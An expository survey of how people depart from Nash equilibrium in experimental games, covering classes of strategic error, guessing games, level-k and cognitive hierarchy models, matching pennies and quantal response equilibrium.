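# Systematic errors in strategic interaction: how people depart from equilibrium play in experiments and markets

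## What equilibrium asks of players, and four ways to fall short

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's actions as well as their own. Economists use it to model auctions, bargaining, elections and price wars. Its central tool is Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. For about four decades, experimenters have tested the predictions of equilibrium by paying people to play simple games. People often depart from those predictions, and they tend to do so in the same direction from one experiment to the next. Researchers in behavioural game theory record these departures and try to explain them.

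### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of options for each player, a rule that turns everyone's choices into an outcome, and a payoff for each player from each outcome. A strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where they might have to choose, given what they know at that point. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff (the average payoff, weighted by probability), given a belief about what the others will do.

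Two drivers meet on a narrow lane, and each can keep left or keep right. If they both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely, and otherwise they crash. Keeping left is a best response for a driver who expects the other to keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, and Britain follows the first and France the second. An English driver who keeps left in France because he expects others to do the same is making a best response to a false belief about how they drive.

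That driver shows why it helps to separate the assumptions behind equilibrium. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, describe it as an "equilibrium in beliefs", which means that players choose rationally given their beliefs about each other, and those beliefs are correct. The second requirement is much stronger. Even if every player is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on, this rules out almost nothing in many games, because nearly every choice is rational under some belief. The precision of equilibrium predictions comes mostly from the assumption that players forecast each other correctly. Friedman (2019) calls both perfect choice and perfect forecasting unrealistic.

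### When one player knows more

In many games, players also have private information, which is relevant to payoffs but unknown to the other players. A seller may know the faults of a car, or a bidder may have a geologist's report on an oil field. A strategy must then specify an action for each piece of information the player might have ("bid high if the report is good, stay away if it is bad"). In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, and players correctly infer from others' actions what those others must know.

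*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) gives a simple example. Conditions for a venture are good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. An insider can see the conditions. She earns 1 by taking part when they are good and loses 1 by taking part when they are bad, so she takes part exactly when they are good. An outsider cannot see the conditions and must decide whether to enter without knowing the insider's choice. Staying out pays the outsider 0. Entering pays 1 if the insider takes part. If she does not, an outsider who enters loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

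The insider is absent only in bad conditions, so an outsider who enters alone always loses 5. His expected payoff from entering is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, so he should stay out. Now suppose he knows that the insider takes part three times in four but does not connect her absence with bad conditions. He then expects to lose 1 or 5 in the usual proportions when alone, an average of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2. Entering seems to have an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = +1/4, so he enters and loses 1/2 on average.

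He correctly predicted what the insider would do, and his choice was right given the value he put on entry. But he got that value wrong because he misjudged what the insider's actions revealed. Equilibrium with private information therefore requires players to do three separate things: predict what others will do, infer what those actions reveal, and choose the best response.

### Four classes of error

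Eyster's (2019) chapter in the *Handbook of Behavioral Economics*, *Errors in strategic reasoning*, sorts the departures into four classes: misprediction of others' actions, underinference, misinference and failure to best respond. The three requirements of equilibrium give four classes because people can learn too little from what others do (underinference) or learn the wrong thing (misinference).

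An invented card game can illustrate all four ways to fall short. A dealer lays a card face down, red or black with equal chance. Ann and Ben each get a private hint about its colour. Each hint is right three times in four, and mistakes in the two hints are independent. Carl gets no hint, and everybody knows this. Ann moves first, then Carl, then Ben, all in full view. Each may bet on red, bet on black or pass. The house pays $10 for a right bet and collects $15 for a wrong one.

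A player who is 75 per cent sure of the colour expects to gain 0.75 × $10 − 0.25 × $15 = $3.75 from a bet, while one who is only 50 per cent sure expects to lose $2.50. In equilibrium, Ann bets on the colour of her hint. Carl copies her, since her bet is the only evidence he has. Ben bets when his hint agrees with Ann's bet, because two agreeing hints make the odds nine to one and the expected gain $7.50. He passes when they disagree, because the two hints cancel out.

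Suppose that Ben's hint is black and that Ann and Carl have both bet on red. He should pass. He can lose money in the following ways:

- **Misprediction.** Ben thinks red is Ann's lucky colour and that she bets on it whatever her hint. He is wrong about her. But if he were right, her bet would carry no news, so he relies on his own hint and bets on black.
- **Underinference.** Ben knows that Ann bets on red about half the time and on black about half the time. It does not occur to him that her hint lies behind her bet. He too bets on black.
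- **Misinference.** Ben sees that bets reflect hints, and counts two hints for red, one from Ann and one from Carl. Ann's cancels his own and Carl's tips the balance, so he is 75 per cent sure of red and bets on it. But Carl had no hint, and Ben has counted Ann's twice.
- **Failure to best respond.** Ben works out correctly that the chances are even. He then overlooks that a loss costs more than a win pays, and bets anyway.

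Each mistake costs Ben $2.50 on average. Someone who watched only the bets could not tell whether he mispredicts Ann or underinfers, since he bets on black either way. Asking him beforehand how often Ann would bet on red would distinguish the two mistakes, because he would answer "always" if he made one and "half the time" if he made the other. Much of the experimental work on strategic errors looks for treatments in which two explanations of the same choice make different predictions.

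### First encounters, and what money can show

People can reach an equilibrium by learning or by reasoning, as Crawford (2019) explains in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*. Players who play the same game many times with changing partners adjust toward whatever would have given them a higher payoff, and this tends to lead to some equilibrium even if the players are naive. Without practice, they must all independently reason their way to the same equilibrium, which is a lot to expect outside the simplest games.

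People often can't practice the decisions where practice would be most useful. Crawford's examples are marriages and careers; Cohen and Li point out that a company is acquired once and a litigant settles or goes to trial once. When people can practice, their first choices can determine which equilibrium they reach. John Van Huyck, Joseph Cook and Raymond Battalio had groups of seven people repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 14 in a game with more than one equilibrium. Crawford (2009) uses this game in *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models of Strategic Thinking* to explain why initial play matters. Groups whose median first choice was seven or lower ended almost exactly at the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 3, according to the slides of the *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"*. Groups that began higher settled on a different equilibrium. An analyst who knew only that learning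 converges could not have predicted which equilibrium each group would reach.

Laboratories suit this work because equilibrium predictions depend on details such as who knows what, and who knows that they know it, and an experimenter can control those details by reading the rules aloud to everyone. The experimenter also sets the money payoffs, works out the equilibrium from them, and pays subjects according to how they do, so that errors cost them money. To study first encounters, experimenters pair anonymous strangers from a large pool, change the partners every round and withhold the results until the end. Some designs also record which payoffs a subject looks up, what teammates write to each other in chat, or what a subject expects the opponent to do.

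Crawford estimates that well-motivated subjects who understand the game choose in line with rationality 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They avoid dominated strategies (options that do worse than some other option whatever the others do) more than 90 per cent of the time, but they are much less willing to count on others to do the same. This looks like good evidence that the trouble lies in forecasting what others will do. But the estimate covers only subjects who understand the game, so a critic could reply that the real failure is in understanding it.

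People also care about more than money. A player who gives up $5 so that a stranger can have $10 may be generous, and one who pays to hurt a rival may be spiteful, but neither has necessarily made a mistake. If Ann passes on a bet worth $3.75 because she hates to lose $15, she is averse to risk. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, tested this point by having people play games and judge normative principles, then letting them reconsider where their choices and judgments conflicted. A deviation counted as a mistake only if the person would have changed it, and most deviations turned out to be preferences. The result covers particular principles and games, and the two researchers want others tried, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a choice an error.

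Experimenters meet that burden in several ways. They measure each subject's taste for risk separately, with simple lotteries. They look for errors that run against the suspected motive. For example, risk aversion can explain why someone turns down a good gamble, but not why they accept one that loses on average. They also replace the human opponent with a computer, so subjects have no opponent's earnings to raise out of kindness or cut out of spite.

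### Wrong beliefs or faulty reasoning

The main surveys differ most in how much of the error they attribute to mistaken beliefs about other players. Crawford and colleagues concentrate on people's first encounters with a game and on the level-k model, in which a player at each level best responds to the level just below. They assume that players understand the game and, apart from random slips, respond rationally to some belief, so nearly every error they study has to be a wrong prediction of what others will do. Eyster's classes of error cover what people learn from others as fully as what they predict about them. The errors in Niederle and Vespa's *Cognitive Limitations* (2023) hardly depend on other people. In its leading examples, computers with announced rules play the other parts or there is no other player, and it closes with college applications and the choice of health insurance.

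This difference reflects a dispute about causes. On a belief-based explanation, people best respond but have the wrong idea of what others will do. Level-k is one such account. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, surveys another, in which people form expectations from coarse statistics that lump different situations together. On a reasoning-based explanation, the error lies in the person's own reasoning and would occur even if nobody else were involved. The usual candidate is a failure of contingent thinking, in which people choose badly when a problem is presented in the ordinary way but well when the presentation directs their attention to the events that matter. The two explanations make different predictions when a computer plays the opponent and the experimenter tells the subject exactly what rule it follows. If the error comes from beliefs,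 it should largely disappear, because the subject no longer has to forecast what the opponent will do. If it comes from reasoning, it should persist, because the subject still has to work out what the rule implies, and a clearer presentation should reduce it even though the opponent stays the same.

Underinference can be read as a false belief or as an error of inference. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, modelled players who predict how often others take each action but underestimate how far those actions depend on private information. On the first reading, players falsely believe that an opponent acts the same way on average whatever the opponent knows, so announcing the opponent's rule should correct the mistake. Cohen and Li read it as a pure error of inference, which would remain even after the rule was announced. They cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in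 which subjects bid against computers that copied the subjects' own past bids. The results went against the false-belief reading.

Computer opponents are an imperfect test because they change more than beliefs. Fong used robots to separate limits of reasoning from beliefs about opponents and from social preferences, and found that subjects' depth of strategic thinking varied less from game to game against robots than against people. A difference between play against humans and against machines may therefore have several sources. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* instead tests whether limited ability causes bounded reasoning by using only subjects' choices, without asking for their beliefs.

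Puzzles without a strategic opponent give cleaner evidence that reasoning can fail by itself. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize sits behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows is empty, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, yet Daniel Friedman found in 1998 that most subjects stay put. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) explains both this error and the tendency to offer too much for a company of unknown value with one assumption, that people reason only a step or two along the chain of causes between what they know and what they want to know.

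Although reasoning fails in such puzzles, mistaken beliefs may also cause errors in games. Moser attributes a substantial part of the winner's curse, the losses of buyers who ignore that winning is a sign of lower value, to mistakes in hypothetical thinking. Koch and Penczynski (2014), in *The Winner's Curse*, compared a simple auction with a transformed version that does not require bidders to reason about future events, and also had subjects bid against naive computer bidders. Both changes altered play, and they concluded that people have trouble with both conditional reasoning and beliefs about other bidders.

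## Guessing a fraction of the average

In a game without private information, players have nothing to infer from each other's moves. They only have to forecast those moves and respond well. In the best-known game of this kind, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

Economists call this game the beauty contest, after a passage in which John Maynard Keynes compared investors to readers entering a newspaper competition. The readers had to pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the one whose picks came closest to the group's average taste. To win, a reader had to set aside his own taste and guess what the others would pick, knowing that they were guessing too.

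### Two routes to zero

The average cannot be more than 100, so two thirds of it cannot be more than 66.7. A rational player therefore guesses no higher than 66.7, since a higher guess never does better and sometimes does worse. A player who also believes that the others are rational expects them to stay within this limit, and so guesses no higher than 44.4. If the player believes that the others believe this about each other, the limit drops to 29.6. Each further step multiplies the limit by two thirds. After ten steps it is 1.7, and 0 is the only guess that is never ruled out.

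Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium. If all the others choose 0, no player gains by choosing a different number. In any other set of choices, the player with the highest number is above two thirds of the average and could improve their chances by choosing a lower one.

A player can also start by assuming that the others pick at random. Their average will then be about 50, and the best guess is two thirds of that, or 33.3. (This ignores the effect of the player's own guess on the average, which shrinks as the group grows.) If everyone works this out, the best guess is 22.2, and repeating the reasoning gives 14.8, then 9.9. This process also leads to 0, but each step uses a specific forecast of the others' guesses, whereas elimination only rules out numbers that no forecast could justify.

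A guess of 0 is bad unless nearly everyone else also guesses about 0. If the group's average is 35 and the target is two-thirds of the average, the winning number is about 23.

### Where people stop

Nagel (1995) ran ten sessions of 15 to 18 people for *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Participants sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds with the same group. After each round, Nagel wrote all the numbers, their average and the target on the blackboard. In each round, the winner got 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) and everyone else got nothing. The fraction was one half in three sessions, two thirds in four, and four thirds in the other three. With four thirds, repeated best replies starting from an average of 50 climb towards 100 instead of falling to 0.

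Nobody chose 0 in the first round of the sessions with one half or two thirds, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. The average guess in the two-thirds sessions was 36.7. Guesses clustered near 33 and 22 when the fraction was two thirds, and near 25 and 12.5 when it was one half. These numbers are the result of multiplying 50 by the fraction once or twice. Almost half of all guesses in these sessions were close to one of them, and few fell in between. Only 6 to 10 per cent of guesses corresponded to multiplying three or more times.

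The sessions in which the target was four thirds of the average help to show whether people eliminated dominated guesses or replied to a forecast of the average. No guess is dominated in those sessions, so elimination cannot explain why people still moved away from 50 in the right direction. Their median guess was 66, about one step up from 50.

Stopping after two steps of reasoning was close to optimal in the two-thirds sessions. The best guess would have been about 25, and about a quarter of the subjects guessed near that number. They would have beaten a player who chose the equilibrium guess of 0.

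Guesses fell over the four rounds when the target was two thirds or one half of the average. In one two-thirds session the median went from 33 to 29, 14 and then 10. When the target was one half, more than half of the guesses were below 1 by the last round, although only three people out of 48 chose exactly 0. When it was four thirds, 68 per cent chose 100 in the last round. People guessed lower mainly because they reasoned from a lower starting point, rather than because they learned to reason more deeply. Nagel counted steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Two steps was the most common depth in each later round, at 31, 46 and 48 per cent of choices in the two-thirds sessions.

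Nagel preferred a simpler account, in which people look back at how far below the previous average they should have guessed and adjust in that direction. About 73 per cent of adjustments fitted it.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

The level-k model turns this pattern into a general theory. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, give a compact definition. Start with a level-0 behaviour s⁰, which involves no thought about other players, and a distribution D, where D(k) is the share of players at level k. Then for every k of 1 or more,

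sᵏ = a best response to the belief that all others play sᵏ⁻¹.

The forecast for the whole population is the average of s⁰, s¹, s² and so on, weighted by D. If level-0 players choose uniformly at random from 0 to 100, level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players guess 22.2 and level-3 players guess 14.8.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model in 2004. A level-k player in their model does not think that everyone is exactly one step behind. He believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. He gives each level m below his own the weight

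D(m) / [D(0) + D(1) + … + D(k−1)],

and best responds to that mixture.

Suppose 20 per cent of a large group are at level 0, 40 per cent at level 1, 30 per cent at level 2 and 10 per cent at level 3. A level-1 player guesses 33.3 in both models because he expects everyone else to be at level 0. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy expects a third of the others to be at level 0 and two thirds at level 1, so he forecasts an average of 38.9 and guesses 25.9. A level-3 player forecasts 34.6 and guesses 23.0.

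If a level 4 player joins the group, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that he guesses 22.3, the winning number, because his beliefs about the whole group are correct. The level-k model predicts that he guesses 9.9 and loses. Extra steps of reasoning bring a cognitive-hierarchy player closer to the right answer but can take a level-k player past it. In both models, all players believe that they have reasoned further than everyone else, which cannot be true of all of them. Camerer (2015), in *Cognitive Hierarchy Process Models of Strategic Thinking in Games*, treats this as a natural limit on how well people guess what others will do.

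When researchers fit these models to data, they usually let players at each level make random errors. Random errors alone do not explain the clusters of guesses one and two steps of reasoning from 50, since quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors but correctly allow for each other's, does not produce them.

### Sixteen guesses per person

A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it. A person who guesses 22 may be at level 2, but they may also have ruled out everything above 66.7, assumed the other guesses would be spread evenly over what was left, and taken two thirds of the resulting average, 33.3, or they may just like the number.

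In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had each person play 16 different games. In each game, two players guessed at the same time. Each player had a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. A player earned more the closer his guess was to his target times his partner's guess. Partners changed every game and players learned the results only at the end, as is usual in studies of how people first respond to a game.

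In one of the games, you must guess between 300 and 500 and your target is 0.7. Your partner must guess between 100 and 900 and has a target of 1.5. The rules of thought give different answers:

- **Level 1** expects the middle of the partner's range, 500, and guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350.
- **Level 2** expects a level-1 partner, who takes the middle of your range, 400, and guesses 600. The reply is 420.
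- **Level 3** expects a level-2 partner to guess 1.5 × 350 = 525, and replies with 367.5.
- **Equilibrium** is 500. The two targets multiply to 1.05, which is more than 1, so a chain of best replies creeps upwards until it hits your limit.

A person's guesses over 16 games can identify the rule they follow. Of 88 subjects, 43 each matched a single rule to within half a point in at least seven games, although they had between 200 and 800 whole numbers to choose from each time. That many matches could not plausibly occur by chance.

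Costa-Gomes and Crawford then assigned each of the 88 subjects to the rule that best fit their guesses, allowing for errors. Because even the best-fitting rule could fit poorly, they also checked whether another subject's guesses predicted a person's choices better than the rule did. They also used the order in which subjects clicked on boxes, which most had to do to see the limits and targets, because it gives some idea of the subjects' calculations. A level-1 player, for example, never needs to know the partner's target.

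| Rule | Exact match in seven or more games | Best fit to guesses | Best fit to guesses and clicks, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 29 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Other rules | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 33 |

Most of the subjects who could be classified were at level 1 or 2. The right-hand column also leaves more than a third of the subjects unexplained.

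Costa-Gomes and Crawford attribute the errors of the 35 people who matched a level exactly to wrong beliefs about their partners, since nobody could hit such precise numbers without understanding the game. The experimenters told a separate group of 148 people what rule a computer followed, taught them to work out its guesses, and had them play against it. A large majority could find the right reply, even when the computer played the equilibrium, so the arithmetic is within most people's reach. But about a fifth of the recruits dropped out or failed a comprehension test before the games began, and the result leaves open whether even those who remained would have found the right reply without training.

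### What does level 0 do?

A level-k model's predictions depend on the guess the researcher assumes for level 0. If level 0 guessed 100 instead of averaging 50, levels 1 to 3 in the two-thirds game would guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and a person who guessed 30 would be at level 3 instead of roughly level 1. Data from games with a fraction of four thirds can settle which assumption is better. If level 0 guesses 100 in those games, every higher level also guesses 100, so the model cannot explain clusters of lower guesses.

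Other games have no obvious midpoint to use as level 0. In Keynes's competition, the natural starting point is the face a reader actually finds prettiest. Models of deception usually start with someone who tells the truth or believes what he hears. Researchers who apply level-k to auctions must likewise choose how a naive bidder behaves. Richer versions of level 0 can greatly improve forecasts, according to Wright and Leyton-Brown, but a level 0 fitted to data may include some of the strategic thinking it is supposed to lack.

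Their formal test counts a rule as nonstrategic if a person can follow it by giving every outcome of the game a single score and then looking only at the scores. "Pick the row with my highest possible payoff" passes. They prove that no such rule can represent strategic behaviour, which they define as behaviour that takes some account of other players' payoffs and shows some concern for one's own. The test limits what researchers may call level 0, but many rules pass it and it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

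### Do people keep their level?

If a level measures something about a person, it should carry over from one game to the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this with four new matrix games, in which players try to undercut each other, and a set of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games. The strict version of the claim is that each person has the same level in every game. A weaker version lets levels change but requires the ranking of players to hold, so if one player has a higher level than another in one game, they never have a lower level in a different game.

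They did not find strong consistency between the two families of games. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski got a similar result when they compared guessing games with games of hide-and-seek. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri found some consistency among several versions of hide-and-seek, so levels may be more consistent across closely related games.

These findings count against treating a level as a stable measure of ability, like IQ. They are less damaging if a level reflects what someone thinks of the other players, as Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016) point out in *Who is Strategic?*. A person can reasonably expect others to be good at hide-and-seek and bad with fractions. But if everyone's level can change freely with the game, the model no longer predicts a particular person's choice in a new game. It can still predict the mixture of choices in a group, provided that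 most people continue to reason at level 1 or 2.

### Low ability or a low opinion of others

A level-1 player may be unable to think further, or he may doubt that his opponents think at all. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* separates these explanations by having each subject play two versions of a game that differ only in the opponent's payoffs. Both versions use the same numbers for those payoffs but attach them to different options.

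When the numbers are moved, an opponent with any method of playing, even a silly one such as "go for my lucky number", will follow them to their new places. So a subject has reason to change his own choice only if he thinks the opponent has a method. Some subjects change exactly as they should against a fully rational opponent. Others change in a way that makes sense only if they think the opponent has a method but may not be rational, so they can reason about another person's thinking without assuming it is sound.

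At least 60 per cent of subjects in the experiment had this gap, and they earned more on average than those without it. For them, a low level isn't a sign of low ability. But the calculation assumes that subjects respond rationally to whatever they believe, which a sceptic would question.

Fragiadakis and colleagues tested that assumption directly. They had Stanford undergraduates play 20 two-person guessing games, then gave them a surprise second task. They classified a participant if at least eight of the 20 guesses matched a known rule to within half a point. Of the 150 participants, 45 met this criterion: 26 at levels 1 to 3, 15 at equilibrium and four who eliminated dominated guesses.

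In the second task, 76 people played the same games in the opposite role, against a computer that repeated the guesses they had made about 45 minutes earlier. The computer did not show them those guesses, but someone who had reached a number by reasoning could do so again and then work out the best reply. Among classified subjects, 81 per cent gave the exact best reply in at least eight games, compared with only 20 per cent of the rest.

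Thirty other people replied to a guess they could see on the screen. In 600 attempts, they were off by more than half a point at most six times, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

To test whether the unclassified people had simply forgotten what they did, a different group of 63 had the easier task of repeating their old guesses. Of the unclassified people in that group, 40 per cent repeated their guesses in at least eight games, against 72 per cent of the classified. They seem to have relied little on raw memory, because 20 people who had to recall guesses that followed no pattern remembered about four out of 20. So some people have a rule of their own that they can repeat but cannot reply to. One subject ignored her partner and multiplied her own target by the middle of her own range in 19 of the 20 games.

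This result separates two groups of subjects that the usual argument over beliefs and reasoning treats as one. People who fit a level seem to choose it deliberately, since they were no worse at replying to their old guesses than at repeating them. The belief-based explanation looks right for them. Most people fit no level, and most of those could neither repeat their guesses reliably nor reply to them, so it is hard to see what belief they could have been responding to. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, also start from the observation that a substantial minority of players often fail to best respond.

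Ten unclassified people replied well to their own earlier play, so there is room for new strategic theories. Fragiadakis and colleagues looked for one but found only individual rules, with no pattern that covered more than a handful of people.

### Levels over a long relationship

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always earns a higher payoff in a single round, so applying level-k round by round explains little, because every level from 1 up defects. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, instead apply levels to whole plans, such as "always defect" or "cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect".

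Their 394 subjects at Purdue University played 25 repeated games with changing partners. After each round, a game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. At the start of each game, each subject chose one of ten plans. In the first and last games, subjects also estimated how likely others were to choose each plan, and earned more for accurate estimates.

Subjects' stated beliefs matter because players at different levels can choose the same plan. When cooperation paid least, "always defect" was the best reply both to someone who picks a plan at random, which makes it a level-1 choice, and to someone who always defects, which makes it a level-2 choice. A subject who always defected and was certain that others would too is therefore at level 2. Another subject also always defected, but she split her belief equally between "always defect" and a plan that punishes each defection twice, so she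 fits neither level.

A person counts as level 1 if her beliefs are close to an even spread over the ten plans and her choice is close to the best reply, with closeness measured by the money lost. At level 2, her beliefs are close to some mixture of the plans that level 1 might choose. Gill and Rosokha set the permitted error at the value that put the most people in exactly one level. In the first game, 15 per cent of people fitted only level 1, 20 per cent only level 2, and 35 per cent both. By the last game, the shares were 8, 33 and 26 per cent. The method is fairly blunt because it often fails to separate the two levels, though the results held under several other ways of setting the error.

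Ability did play a part. The subjects also took a test of visual pattern puzzles, similar to those in IQ tests. Among subjects classified in exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience made a bigger difference, raising that chance by 22 percentage points between the first game and the last.

That rise need not mean deeper thought. After 24 games a person may expect others to defect because she has watched them do it, and her beliefs will then look like level 2 even if she never asked herself why they defect. The link with puzzle scores is harder to explain this way, because it did not depend on experience. It suggests that a low level is partly a matter of ability, but the difference was only 9 points, so opinions about other people could also matter a lot.

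## Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Unlike the beauty contest, matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player makes one definite choice. Two players, Row and Column, move at the same time. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row wins on Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and Column wins otherwise. In the version that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt used, the winner gets 80 cents and the loser gets 40. Whatever they choose, the loser would have done better by switching, so in equilibrium both players must randomise.

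### Why a bigger prize should change nothing

A player will randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff. Let p be the chance that Row plays Top. Column's expected payoffs are

Left: 40p + 80(1 − p)
Right: 80p + 40(1 − p)

and these are equal only if p = 1/2. Now let W be Row's prize when the result is Top and Left, and let q be the chance that Column plays Left. Row's expected payoffs are

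Top: Wq + 40(1 − q)
Bottom: 40q + 80(1 − q)

and these are equal when Wq = 40, so q = 40/W. If W is 80, Column plays Left half the time. If W rises to 320, Column plays Left one time in eight.

Row still plays Top half the time, because Row's mixture must keep Column indifferent and W does not appear in Column's payoffs. Column plays Left less often, by just enough to keep Row indifferent between Top and Bottom despite the bigger prize.

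### What people did

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt paired games in which students played much as equilibrium predicts with versions in which changed payoffs moved play far from the prediction. For matching pennies, they changed only W, and the students played each version once.

| Row's prize for Top and Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
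|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players went for the big prize and avoided the small one, a pattern economists call the own-payoff effect. Column players anticipated this and chose each option in proportions fairly close to equilibrium. Most players in both roles chose the option that paid more, given what the other side did. With the prize at 320 cents, Top paid Row about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74.

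Another of their pairs used the traveller's dilemma. Two people each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the higher claimant pays R to the lower. If the other person claims 300, claiming 299 instead of 300 loses one cent and gains R. Undercutting by one cent is profitable in the same way at every claim above 180, so the only equilibrium for any R above one cent is for both to claim 180. When R was 180 cents, close to 80 per cent of the students claimed 180. When it was 5 cents, about the same share claimed 300.

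A larger R increases how much a player loses by misjudging the other, though it leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Someone who claims 300 against a claim of 180 gets 175 cents when R is 5, and nothing when R is 180. If people sometimes make mistakes, and others know that they do, a high claim is a sensible gamble when R is 5 but a terrible one when R is 180.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this idea into a theory. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and each correctly allows for the others' mistakes. In the usual version, the logit, a player chooses option j with probability

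pⱼ = exp(λuⱼ) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂) + …]

where uⱼ is the expected payoff of option j, given how often the other players actually choose each of their options. Those players follow the same formula, so the probabilities of all players have to fit together, as in a Nash equilibrium.

The number λ measures how precisely people respond to differences in expected payoff. At λ = 0 they choose at random. As λ grows, smaller differences affect their choices more, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(λ × the difference in expected payoff).

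Jack Ochs's 1995 experiment shows how the formula produces the own-payoff effect. Row's prize for Top and Left was four times the prize for Bottom and Right, and losers got nothing. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in five. Turocy (2016) works through the game in *Doing statistical game theory*, using prizes in 1982 cents of 1.114 and 0.2785 for Row and 1.114 for Column.

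Suppose that λ is 1.5 and that Column starts out choosing each side half the time. Top then pays Row 0.557 on average and Bottom 0.139. The odds of Top are exp(1.5 × 0.418), or about 1.9 to 1, so Row plays it 65 per cent of the time. Column now does better with Right and cuts Left to 38 per cent, which makes Top less attractive, and Row reduces it to 59 per cent. These adjustments settle at 61 per cent for Top and 41 per cent for Left. If Row's two prizes were equal, both players would choose each option half the time at any λ. Row plays Top more often when Top's prize is bigger because Column, who also makes mistakes, doesn't switch to Right often enough to cancel the advantage of the bigger prize.

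Ochs's players did something similar for most of the experiment. Over three blocks of 16 rounds, Row players chose Top 53, 57 and then 61 per cent of the time, and Column players chose Left 37, 39 and 30 per cent. Turocy's best-fitting values of λ for these blocks were 1.8, 1.6 and 3.3. In the last four rounds Row players chose Top 46 per cent of the time, which the model cannot produce at any λ, and the best fit jumped to the Nash equilibrium.

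A second method of estimating λ, which calculates expected payoffs directly from the observed choices, gave an estimate of zero for those last rounds, which corresponds to choosing at random. Turocy also ran 100 simulations of 50 plays each by players whose true λ was 1.5, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. So λ is hard to estimate precisely from small samples, and a change in the estimate from one block of rounds to the next does not necessarily mean that people have learned anything.

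### Can noise explain anything?

Quantal response equilibrium explains choices by supposing that people misjudge the value of each option by a random amount. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raised the main objection to it in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that, if the analyst can freely choose the pattern of these errors, the theory can fit any behaviour in any single game, provided every option has some chance of being chosen.

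Suppose that Bottom pays 10 cents more than Top, yet 90 per cent of people choose Top. An analyst could fit this exactly by assuming that people overvalue Top by 11 cents 90 per cent of the time and undervalue it by 99 cents the rest of the time. These errors average zero and make Top look a cent better 90 per cent of the time, but they don't explain why people choose Top.

Defenders reply that almost nobody uses the theory this way. The logit formula assumes that errors on different options are independent and follow the same distribution, which rules out the trick with Top. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, makes this point and uses a broader version, regular quantal response equilibrium, which does not rely on the logit formula. It mainly requires that people choose better options more often than worse ones and choose an option more often when its payoff rises.

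Even these mild conditions rule out most outcomes in Ochs's game. If Column played Left less than 20 per cent of the time, Bottom would pay Row more, and Row would mostly choose it. But then Left would pay Column more, and Column would choose it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption. So Column must play Left more than 20 per cent of the time. Top then pays Row more, so Row plays it more than half the time, which keeps Left below 50 per cent. These limits allow 15 per cent of the possible combinations of Row's and Column's choice frequencies. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* also uses an asymmetric matching-pennies game to argue that the theory strongly restricts the data even without a particular formula.

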